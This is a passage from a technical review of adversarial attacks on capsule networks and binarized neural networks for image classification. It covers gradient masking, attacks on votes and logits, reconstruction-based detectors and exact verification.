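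The experiments set no limit on perturbation size and measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network predict a particular wrong class, here chosen at random. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. The fourth attack builds a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, by averaging FGSM steps until accuracy falls below 50%. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations, so a larger number means the network was harder to fool.

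| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | Convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | Convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Universal | Convolutional | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
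| | Capsule | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

Whether capsule networks are harder to fool than convolutional networks depends on the attack and the dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack must change an image more to fool the capsule network than the convolutional one on MNIST, but much less on CIFAR-10, and there is almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST. The gradient-free Boundary Attack also needs a larger change for the capsule network on MNIST and a smaller one on CIFAR-10, but it needs a clearly smaller one on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN as well. DeepFool needs nearly twice as large a change for the capsule network on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it needs a smaller one. Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks are not more robust in general and that it is hard to say which design is more vulnerable.

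The perturbation sizes reported for DeepFool on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN capsule networks are probably too high. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, while Carlini-Wagner must reach a random target. DeepFool should therefore need a smaller perturbation, because the nearest wrong class can't be further away than the target. On the convolutional networks it does, by 24% to 39%. On these three capsule networks it needs a larger one, which should not happen if DeepFool is working properly. The two attacks used different random samples of images, but with at least 500 images each, that is unlikely to explain the reversal.

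If an untargeted attack reduced the perturbation needed as much for capsule networks as it does for convolutional networks, the smallest perturbations for capsule networks would be about 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.37 on SVHN, compared with 0.31 and 0.41 for convolutional networks. On MNIST, capsule networks would still require a larger perturbation, about 1.4 compared with 1.07. This is a rough estimate.

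Universal perturbations had to be much larger to fool capsule networks than convolutional networks, by a factor of 3.5 on SVHN. But Michels and colleagues also report that the smaller patterns computed on the convolutional networks fooled the capsule networks too. Small universal patterns that fool capsule networks evidently exist, and the FGSM steps on the capsule network itself didn't find them, so the difference in size may overstate how robust capsule networks are.

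MNIST is the only dataset on which capsule networks were harder to fool than convolutional networks with both the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack. Because capsule networks are hard to train on complex images, Michels and colleagues used a three-layer capsule network for MNIST but a different architecture, with three convolutional capsule layers, for CIFAR-10. The change in ranking could therefore come from the images, the architecture or both.

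### Attacking the votes instead of the output

Gu and colleagues asked whether the routing itself was getting in the attacker's way. An ordinary attack on a capsule network treats the logarithm of each output capsule's length as the score of that class and raises the cross-entropy loss J:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J\big(\operatorname{softmax}(Z),\,y\big), \qquad Z_j = \log\|v_j(x+\delta)\|.$$

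Gu and colleagues call this attack Caps-Attack. Its gradient has to pass backwards through every round of routing, where the weights and outputs depend on each other. They conjecture that this obfuscates the gradient. The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), but they point out that several rounds of routing are not easy to approximate.

Their alternative, Vote-Attack, leaves the routing out. It averages the N votes for each class with equal weights, squashes the average and uses its length as the score:

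$$Z_j = \log\Big\|\,g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\Big)\Big\|.$$

The attacker runs PGD on this simpler function, then tests the finished image on the full network, including routing. If the starting preferences are zero, the first round of routing gives every vote the same weight, 1/M for M classes, so s is the average vote multiplied by N/M. Apart from that scale factor, Vote-Attack is an attack on a network that stops after one round. Later rounds can change the weights of the votes but not the votes, so routing can do little to recover the correct class once the attacker has deflected most votes for it and aligned the votes for a wrong one.

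To test this, Gu and colleagues built a capsule network on top of a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18. The two networks had almost equal clean accuracy, at 92.8% and 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.2% and 94.5% on SVHN. The L-infinity budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 (about 12/255) on SVHN. They allowed an L2 distance of 1.0 for the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

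| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: capsules, Caps-Attack | CIFAR-10: capsules, Vote-Attack | SVHN: ResNet-18 | SVHN: capsules, Caps-Attack | SVHN: capsules, Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6 | 44.6 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 49.2 |
| BIM | 0.2 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 50.3 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 34.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 26.6 | 20.8 | 3.1 | 45.8 | 39.3 |
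| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 44.3 | 27.9 |

Under PGD through the routing, the capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the convolutional network fell to zero. Vote-Attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%. On SVHN, its accuracy was 34.8% under PGD and 8.1% under Vote-Attack. Roughly three quarters of the apparent advantage was therefore due to the choice of attack. The two attacks usually used perturbations of similar size, so larger changes don't explain why Vote-Attack was more effective.

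On clean images, most votes for the correct class point in roughly the same direction as the output capsule. Caps-Attack turns them until they are nearly at right angles to it, which makes them irrelevant. Vote-Attack turns more of these votes against the correct class and lengthens the votes that support the strongest wrong class.

The measured robustness depended heavily on how the attack combined the votes. When Gu and colleagues squashed each vote before averaging rather than after, the result was about the same, with 4.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses, robust accuracy was 43.3%, because a few very strong votes dominated the gradient. A researcher who tried only this last version would have concluded that capsules were remarkably robust.

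### Is the remainder real?

Under Vote-Attack, the capsule networks are still slightly harder to fool than ResNet-18. The gap is larger for targeted attacks, where the attacker has to make the network predict one particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD fools ResNet-18 on 99.97% of images but the capsule networks on 75.4%, even when it attacks the votes.

Gu and colleagues still decline to call this robustness, because the capsule network has more parameters, in the matrices that turn capsules into votes, and because a better attack might reduce the remainder further. The second reason seems stronger. The vote matrices hold only about 1.3 million weights, compared with roughly 11 million in a standard ResNet-18. Vote-Attack uses its simplified network on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, which often weakens an attack, so it can probably be improved.

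In a transfer experiment, adversarial examples computed with PGD on a ResNet-18 fooled the CIFAR-10 capsule network 97.5% of the time. With full access to the capsule network, Vote-Attack caused errors on about 95% of the images and Caps-Attack on about 83%. The rates may not cover exactly the same images, but the attack made without access to the capsule network appears to have done at least as well as those with full access, which is one of the usual signs of gradient masking.

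Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the capsule network's use of a ResNet-18 to extract its first capsules. This explains why the transferred examples work, but not why direct attacks do worse. Examples from VGG-19, a convolutional network with a different design, fooled the capsule network 80.4% of the time, almost as often as direct PGD on its output. Examples both made and tested on capsule networks succeeded only 46.4% of the time with Caps-Attack and 55.3% with Vote-Attack. A transfer test that used a second capsule network as the substitute would therefore overstate the capsule network's robustness.

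The remaining advantage is also fragile. Gu and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 test images by up to two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees before attacking. The capsule network's clean accuracy fell only to 86.1%, but its robust accuracy under Vote-Attack fell from 4.83% to 1.15%. The advantage disappears under changes of pose, which capsules are supposed to handle well.

Adversarial training removes most of the difference in robustness between capsule and convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues trained a capsule network and a ResNet-18 against 8-step PGD and attacked them with 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept 43.9% accuracy and the capsule network kept 43.7% under Vote-Attack. On SVHN, the figures were 36.1% for ResNet-18 and 30.4% for the capsule network. Adding Vote-Attack to the training raised the capsule network's accuracy under attack to 44.1% on CIFAR-10 and 34.9%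 on SVHN. The capsule network also had lower clean accuracy throughout, by 3 to 4 points in the versions trained with Vote-Attack. These results may be evidence against a large built-in advantage for capsules.

Other comparisons don't settle the question. *RobCaps*, published in 2023, reports an advantage for capsule networks, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attacks and baselines used. On Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, switching the attack from the output to the votes removed most of a 17-point lead, so an advantage measured by attacking through the routing may be overstated. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, from 2021, tests how capsule networks handle overlapping digits and affine changes such as rotation and scaling, and how well capsules represent meaningful properties. It doesn't test small adversarial perturbations.

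There seem to be no substantial evaluations from 2025 or 2026. *MSPCaps* (2025) introduces a capsule network that combines features at several scales and tests it on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and 10-step BIM attacks. Its large version stayed highly accurate as the attacks grew stronger, but its smallest version was less accurate than the original capsule network once ε passed 0.01. The paper claims better robustness only in comparison with other capsule networks, and neither attack is designed to get around the routing.

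### Detecting attacks by redrawing the image

Some of the same researchers had meanwhile moved from resisting attacks to detecting them. Capsule networks often include a second network that redraws the input from the capsule of the winning class, which designers originally added to improve classification. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used it as a detector. If an attacker alters a 6 so that the network calls it a 1, the redrawn image looks more like a 1 than the input does, and the distance between the two is unusually large. The detector flags any image whose L2 distance exceeds a threshold θ:

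$$\big\|r(v_{f(x)}) - x\big\|_2 > \theta.$$

Here f(x) is the predicted class, v is its capsule and r is the redrawing network. The threshold θ is the 95th percentile of the distances on clean validation images, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of those images.

The reconstruction-based detector worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) reports the undetected rate, which is the share of all attacked images that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, untargeted PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of images, and the detector flagged all of them. It did much worse on SVHN, where 94% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner attempts succeeded without being flagged. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the L2 distance, which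 is a poor measure of visual similarity for larger colour images.

The distance is differentiable, so an attacker can reduce it deliberately. *DARCCC* already included such an attack and conceded that it defeats the detector. Qin and colleagues refined it into a version of PGD with two updates per step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\beta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta,\,y)\big),$$

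$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \alpha(1-\beta)\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\|r(v_{f(x+\delta)}) - (x+\delta)\|_2\big).$$

The first update pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the second makes the image easier to redraw. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two. Qin and colleagues tuned β separately for each network to make the attack as strong as possible.

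They also gave the same kind of detector to two convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. The class-conditional network divided its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and, like the capsule network, redrew the image from the winning group alone. The plain network used the whole layer. Gu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST and added Vote-Attack. The table gives undetected rates, in percent, for untargeted attacks that take the detector into account. Lower rates are better for the defender.

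| Experiment | Capsules | Class-conditional convolutional | Plain convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, MNIST | 37.9 | 87.7 | 70.5 |
| Qin and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 75.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Qin and colleagues, SVHN | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST, capsules attacked through the routing | 78.2 | 81.2 | 92.1 |
| Gu and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST, capsules attacked at the votes | 86.1 | 81.2 | 92.1 |

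Capsule networks do best in all three earlier tests, although the detector hardly helps any network on SVHN. Vote-Attack changes the ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Capsules score 86.1% (lower is better), which is still better than the plain convolutional network's 92.1% but worse than the class-conditional one's 81.2%. The benefit there therefore seems to come from redrawing the image from a single class, which a convolutional network can also do, rather than from capsules or routing.

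The evidence for capsule networks is still strongest on MNIST. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, Vote-Attack raised the capsule networks' undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1%, still below the 87.7% that Qin and colleagues found for the class-conditional convolutional network. These results are only roughly comparable because the two groups trained and attacked their networks separately.

### Attacks that change what people see

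Frosst and colleagues found that some of the images that got past their detector looked like the class the attack was aiming for. When they attacked the SVHN capsule network with 0 as the target class, several of the altered images looked like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, successful attacks aimed at trousers produced images that looked like trousers only when the capsule network was attacked. Such images are hardly adversarial examples, since a person would give the same answer as the network.

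Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this the goal of the defence and called such attacks "deflected". They trained the network to assign the redrawn image to the same class as the original, and combined three detectors. The first is the distance threshold. The second flags an image if another class's capsule redraws it more accurately than the winning capsule does. The third flags an image if the network assigns the redrawn version to a different class.

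They then designed an attack on the detectors, called CC-PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% of clean images wrongly flagged, 28.9% of its attempts fooled the classifier and escaped all three detectors. Two earlier detection methods had missed about 98% of attacks designed for them. However, the 28.9% figure is for targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than untargeted ones. Even before any detection, ordinary targeted PGD succeeded on only 49.3% of images, which is low for a network without adversarial training. Gu and colleagues' capsule network was fooled on 65.9% at almost the same budget, and on 75.4% when they attacked its votes. CC-PGD's success rate may therefore be low partly because its attack on the classifier was weak.

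CC-PGD also doesn't directly target the second detector. Qin and colleagues included a loss term for it, but set the term's weight to zero after finding that any positive weight made the attack worse. They suggest that the term conflicts with the one for the first detector, because all the redrawn images share some information about the background. A different loss might work better, as it did against several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

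To find out whether the surviving attacks were deflected, they recruited people online to label 1,500 SVHN images, with five people labelling each image. All the perturbations were within 16/255. Among images on which the labellers agreed, people saw the attacker's target digit in 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box attacks on a similar convolutional network without the capsule layer.

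The difference is large, but these attacks are a selected group. They were computed on a second network with the same architecture and then transferred to the target, and at most 37.0% of such transfer attacks fooled the target before any detector was applied. Those that also evaded all three detectors may well be the ones that happened to change the digit most visibly. White-box attacks were deflected less often.

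Deflection also has a deeper weakness as a defence, because even if one attack makes visible changes, other changes that fool the network may not be visible. Gu and colleagues inspected successful SVHN attacks on the original detector, with a budget of about 12/255, and found that some images had turned into the target digit and others had not. Deflection was weaker still on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues show one deflected example for each class, using a budget of 25/255 (about three times the usual), but acknowledge that the attacked images "do not reliably resemble the target class".

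## Do one-bit weights and activations resist attack?

A binarized network stores each weight as +1 or −1, and each of its units outputs one of only two values. Engineers designed these networks for phones and small embedded chips. A conventional weight takes up 32 bits, so one-bit weights need up to 32 times less memory, and the hardware can replace most multiplications with fast bitwise operations. A typical layer computes

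$$y = \operatorname{sign}\big(\operatorname{BatchNorm}(Wx)\big), \qquad W_{ij}\in\{-1,+1\},$$

where the sign function gives +1 for zero or more and −1 otherwise. BatchNorm (batch normalization) shifts and rescales the sums so that they centre on zero. Leaving that step out, a unit with weights (+1, −1, +1) and inputs (+1, +1, −1) adds up 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs −1. If the third input flips, the sum becomes +1 and so does the output.

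Gradient descent makes small adjustments to weights, but a weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't change by a small amount. Training software therefore keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, applies the sign function to it on the forward pass, and updates the copy using the straight-through estimator. Some networks binarize only the weights, while others also binarize the activations. Many keep the first and last layers in full precision.

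One-bit activations might make a network more robust because a change to the image that flips no unit in the first binarized layer has no effect on later layers. But a tiny change can flip a unit whose sum is close to zero, and an attacker can search for such units.

### The first experiments

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa ran the first systematic tests in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017). They expected binarized networks to resist attack because they seemed less linear than ordinary networks, and because whatever made them hard to train might also make them hard to attack.

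They compared a small full-precision convolutional network with three binarized versions. The plain version had one-bit weights and activations in its hidden layers. The scaled version also multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned number, to offset the large sums that weights of ±1 produce. The stochastic version randomly redrew the weights of one layer on every run, with probabilities that depended on the stored full-precision values. The table shows percent accuracy on MNIST for the widest networks. In the last column, the attacker ran FGSM on a small ordinary network trained to imitate the target.

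| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9 | 74 | 17 | 73 |
| Plain binarized | 97.7 | 89 | 78 | 39 |
| Scaled binarized | 98.8 | 73 | 16 | 54 |

The plain binarized network looks far more robust than the full-precision one under direct FGSM. The scaled network also has one-bit weights but lacks this advantage, so the number of bits can't be what stopped the attack. The last column weakens the case for robustness even more. An attacker with full access to the plain network left it with 78% accuracy, while an attacker using only an imitation of it reduced its accuracy to 39%, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

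Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected two kinds of gradient masking. The first comes from the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. In one plain binarized network, the logits were about four times larger than in the other versions. Large logits push the softmax to near-certainty, where its gradient vanishes. Galloway and colleagues compared this to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that similarly inflated the logits and that attackers had already broken.

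The second kind comes from discontinuous gradients, and they thought it was harder to overcome. They believed it gave the scaled networks a real advantage against targeted attacks, and that binary units might also learn a better boundary between classes. The evidence for the better boundary was very weak, since it came from a toy network that learned the logical AND of two inputs.

Galloway and colleagues got their best result from stochastic binarized networks. After 100 iterations of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack in the L2 norm, full-precision networks kept at most 1.8% accuracy, plain binarized networks kept between 7% and 22%, and stochastic ones kept between 46% and 71%. The randomness means an attacker faces a different network at every step. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws, but this attack followed the gradient of one draw at a time. The attack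 also hadn't finished after 100 iterations. With 1,000, accuracy on the smallest stochastic network fell from 71% to 38%.

### Larger networks under PGD

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) tested the standard convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with every layer binarized. They used 20 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, starting from either one random point or 20. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The last column is for their own attack, which rescales the logits.

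| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
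| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Going by the PGD columns, binarization looks like a strong defence. The fully binarized VGG-16 kept 59% accuracy when the attacker had 20 tries at each image, while an ordinary VGG-16 fell to 0%.

All but one of the usual checks cast doubt on this apparent robustness. Running PGD for more steps didn't strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision network fooled the binarized networks more often than those made by running PGD on the binarized networks directly. The gradient-free Square Attack also reduced both binary-weight networks to below 2% accuracy. A larger budget did lower accuracy, as it normally should, but Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to the random starting point, which moves the image further from the original when the budget is larger.

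### Rescaling the logits

To see what went wrong, write the gradient that PGD follows in terms of the logits. If aₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x a_k.$$

With only two classes this simplifies to

$$\nabla_x J = p_{\text{wrong}}\,\big(\nabla_x a_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x a_{\text{right}}\big).$$

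The part in brackets is what the attacker needs, because it raises the wrong score and lowers the right one. The factor in front depends on the network's confidence. Suppose the correct class leads by a logit margin of 40. The wrong class then has probability

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{40}} \approx 4\times 10^{-18}.$$

The correct class's probability is so close to 1 that even double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The term that lowers the correct class's score then disappears from the computed gradient, leaving only a tiny multiple of the term that raises the wrong class's score. With margins well above 100, single-precision arithmetic also rounds the wrong class's probability to zero, and PGD leaves the input unchanged.

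Dividing both logits by 40 reduces the margin to 1 and raises the wrong class's probability to 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, which brings both terms back to a usable size. The division doesn't change which class has the higher score, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. The attacker needs no approximation of the network beyond the one used to train it.

The attacker still has to choose how far to rescale the logits, because dividing by too much also weakens the attack. On one adversarially trained network with binary weights, dividing the logits by 10 raised accuracy under PGD from 41.3% to 54.2%. When the logits are nearly equal, the gradient probably points toward a mix of all the wrong classes instead of the closest one.

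Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing the factor. Network Jacobian scaling divides the logits by the average singular value of the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input, which measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the input. This average was about 35 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8 for the full-precision one. If the correct class would still have more than 99% probability, the method shrinks the logits further. Hessian norm scaling tries 100 factors for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to the input.

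The table above uses the first method. Among images that the fully binarized VGG-16 had classified correctly, the attack success rate was 13% for ordinary PGD with one start and 99.99% for the first method. By the same measure, the rate rose from 48% to 100% on the VGG-16 with binary weights and from 71% to 100% on the corresponding ResNet-18.

Vanished gradients explain only part of this. In the ResNet-18 with binary weights, many gradient entries were exactly zero before rescaling and hardly any were afterwards. The fully binarized ResNet-18 had almost no zero entries even before rescaling, yet rescaling still lowered its accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. With ten classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so it can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

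A second repair, using the AutoAttack loss based on differences between logits, points to the same cause because this loss avoids the softmax. PGD with this loss and no rescaling reduced the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.00% accuracy and the fully binarized one to 4.57%.

### Searching for attacks without a gradient

Before this repair existed, the obvious response to a network made of step functions was to stop using gradients. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers. The continuous variables are the changes to the pixels, each between −ε and ε. The whole-number variables record the state of each hidden unit, with h = 1 if its sum a is positive and h = 0 if it is negative. Two inequalities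 tie them together:

$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1-h).$$

Here U and L are the highest and lowest values the sum could take. If h = 0, the first inequality forces a to be at most zero, and if h = 1, the second forces it to be at least zero. The solver maximizes the score of a target class minus the score of the current prediction. If it runs to completion, it finds the best possible attack.

The solver rarely runs to completion. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ε = 0.01, it took 27 seconds per image on average. With 200 units per layer it took 777 seconds, and at larger values of ε most runs hit the 30-minute limit.

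Khalil and colleagues therefore devised IProp, which breaks the problem into one small program per layer:

1. Work out which state of each unit in the last hidden layer would most favour the target class.
2. Pick a few units that are not yet in that state.
3. Find states for the layer below that would switch as many of these as possible without undoing earlier gains, and prefer states close to the current ones.
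4. Repeat down to the input, and look for a change to the pixels within the budget that produces the states wanted in the first layer.
5. Run the altered image through the real network, and keep it if the target class has gained.

They tested IProp on networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 units per layer, using 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and three minutes per attack. IProp fooled nearly all the networks more often than an iterated version of FGSM did. They also plotted the output of a small binarized network as one input changed, next to the output of the smooth approximation that supplies FGSM's gradient. The two curves looked quite different, which suggested that FGSM did worse because of the approximation.

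That diagnosis now seems incomplete. Gupta and Ajanthan compared their rescaled PGD with IProp on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units, and rescaled PGD changed the prediction more often at every budget they tried. The approximate gradient was good enough once rescaling kept the softmax from suppressing it. Khalil and colleagues' experiment shows that FGSM overestimated the robustness of binarized networks, but it had no full-precision baseline, so it can't show how they compare with ordinary networks.

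### Proving that no attack exists

One-bit arithmetic has an advantage for the defender too, because a binarized network translates directly into logic. Take a unit with weights (+1, −1, +1) whose inputs are 0 or 1, and which switches on if the weighted sum is at least 1:

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3 \ge 2.$$

In words, the unit is on when at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is off" and "x₃ is on" are true. A whole network can be written as a long list of such conditions. The researcher adds the conditions that the input stays within the budget and that the network's answer is wrong, then gives the list to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for true and false values that meet every condition. If the solver finds such values, they describe an adversarial example. If it proves that none exist, the network is robust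 on that image. The solver doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect its result, and if it doesn't finish, it reports a timeout rather than robustness.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of this kind. In tests on an MNIST network with five fully connected layers, for up to 95% of the images considered, the method either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. Because that figure counts both outcomes, it is not the share of images on which the network was robust.

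Verifying larger networks took too long until Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the networks in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. An ordinary SAT solver must break each "at least two of three" statement into many simpler ones. Theirs keeps the statement whole and counts how many of its parts are already set to true or false, which made it more than 100 times faster. They also trained the networks to have fewer connections, spread more evenly over the layers, and rounded the input so coarsely that a perturbation could usually move a pixel between only two neighbouring levels.

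These changes made possible the first exact robustness results for convolutional binarized networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under the L-infinity norm. Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster than for full-precision networks of the same design. The share of images that were both correctly classified and provably robust was comparable in most cases.

This result counts against the claim that binarized networks are inherently robust. Jia and Rinard had trained both the binarized and the full-precision networks to be robust, and they had to develop a special method for the binarized ones because ordinary PGD training didn't make them provably robust. Binarized networks are generally about as robust as full-precision ones when robustness is measured by proof instead of by attack. Their advantage is that the proof is feasible. It is also more reliable, because verifiers for full-precision networks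 usually ignore rounding errors, which other researchers have exploited to construct adversarial examples for networks that had passed verification.

A solver can have bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with a solver that handles binarized units directly and writes a proof that a separate program can check.

More recently, *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) turned the search for an adversarial example into an Ising problem, a type of problem from physics where the goal is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting two-valued variables. Here, the energy is the number of pixels the attacker flips plus a penalty for every rule of the network that the arrangement breaks. Special-purpose hardware can minimize such energies quickly.

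The networks were tiny, with seven hidden units and between 41% and 66% accuracy on black-and-white MNIST digits. For the full-size digits, the attacker could flip up to 128 of 256 chosen pixels, a very generous budget. At all four image sizes, one solver found a solution that satisfied every constraint, and Singh and colleagues confirmed that these solutions changed the original networks' predictions. On a smaller two-class problem, Fujitsu's digital annealer took 0.37 seconds and a conventional solver took 61 seconds. The best answer from a D-Wave quantum annealer satisfied only 356 of 1,273 constraints.

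Singh and colleagues call this verification, but these solvers are heuristic and can miss the lowest energy. Like any attack, they can show that a network is not robust, but failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that it is robust.

### Different results on small and large datasets

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, compared seven ways of binarizing a ResNet-18 using ten attacks. They divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, since the binarized networks had lower clean accuracy, especially on ImageNet (54% to 60%, against 69% for full precision). The table shows these normalized accuracies in percent, with the range across the seven binarized networks. The L2 budget is 0.5, and the L-infinity budget is 0.03 except for PGD on ImageNet, where it is 0.003. The last two attacks use only the predicted class.

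| Attack | Norm | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binarized | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity | 7.9 | 0.0–4.6 | 2.5 | 5.7–26.3 |
| PGD | L2 | 25.2 | 1.0–15.6 | 6.2 | 16.6–50.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 34.1 | 6.6–24.9 | 26.6 | 39.9–68.2 |
| Square Attack | L-infinity | 18.2 | 17.5–28.4 | 0.1 | 1.5–10.4 |
| Boundary | L-infinity | 63.7 | 68.1–74.8 | 79.3 | 66.6–71.9 |
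| Evolutionary | L-infinity | 37.8 | 78.5–81.7 | 49.5 | 79.1–84.0 |

In ARBiBench, binarized networks are less robust to white-box attacks than full-precision networks on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result differs from that of Gupta and Ajanthan, whose binarized networks resisted ordinary PGD on the same dataset, most likely because the networks were designed differently. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer. They also tested ImageNet networks with full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors, and found that these showed no gradient masking and that ordinary PGD defeated them completely. The ARBiBench networks seem to behave like these ImageNet networks, although Zhao and colleagues don't report the size of their logits.

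The apparent weakness of binarized networks on CIFAR-10 is also doubtful, because ARBiBench's full-precision baseline looks too strong. PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5 left it with a quarter of its accuracy, while Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-18 kept about 1% at a slightly smaller budget. FGSM left the ARBiBench baseline with 57% and Gupta and Ajanthan's network with 8%. None of the ten attacks in ARBiBench rescales the logits, so its full-precision network, rather than the binarized ones, may have masked gradients.

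The ImageNet result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the normalization. Under L-infinity PGD, the most robust binarized network classified roughly 14% of all images correctly, and the full-precision network less than 2%. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Image resolution made no difference, but the binarized network overtook the full-precision one when they cut the training images per class from 6,000 to 1,200, or when they made both networks an eighth as wide. This suggests that binarization helps when a network has too little data or capacity for its task, perhaps because it limits overfitting.

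But the lead exists only at very small budgets. At the usual budget of 0.03, PGD reduced the accuracy of every binarized network on ImageNet to zero. The network with the largest lead was also the oldest of the seven designs. It predates scaling factors, and Galloway and colleagues suspected gradient masking in networks of this type. A test with rescaled logits would be the obvious next step.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that binarized networks are consistently more robust to black-box attacks, but their results are more mixed. The full-precision network did better against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it beat five of the seven binarized networks on the average of three score-based attacks. The binarized networks did much better against the Evolutionary attack on both datasets, but that attack left them with about 80% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PGD left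 them with less than 5%. Binarization may force an attacker who sees only the network's answers to make more queries, which is useful in practice but is not inherent robustness.

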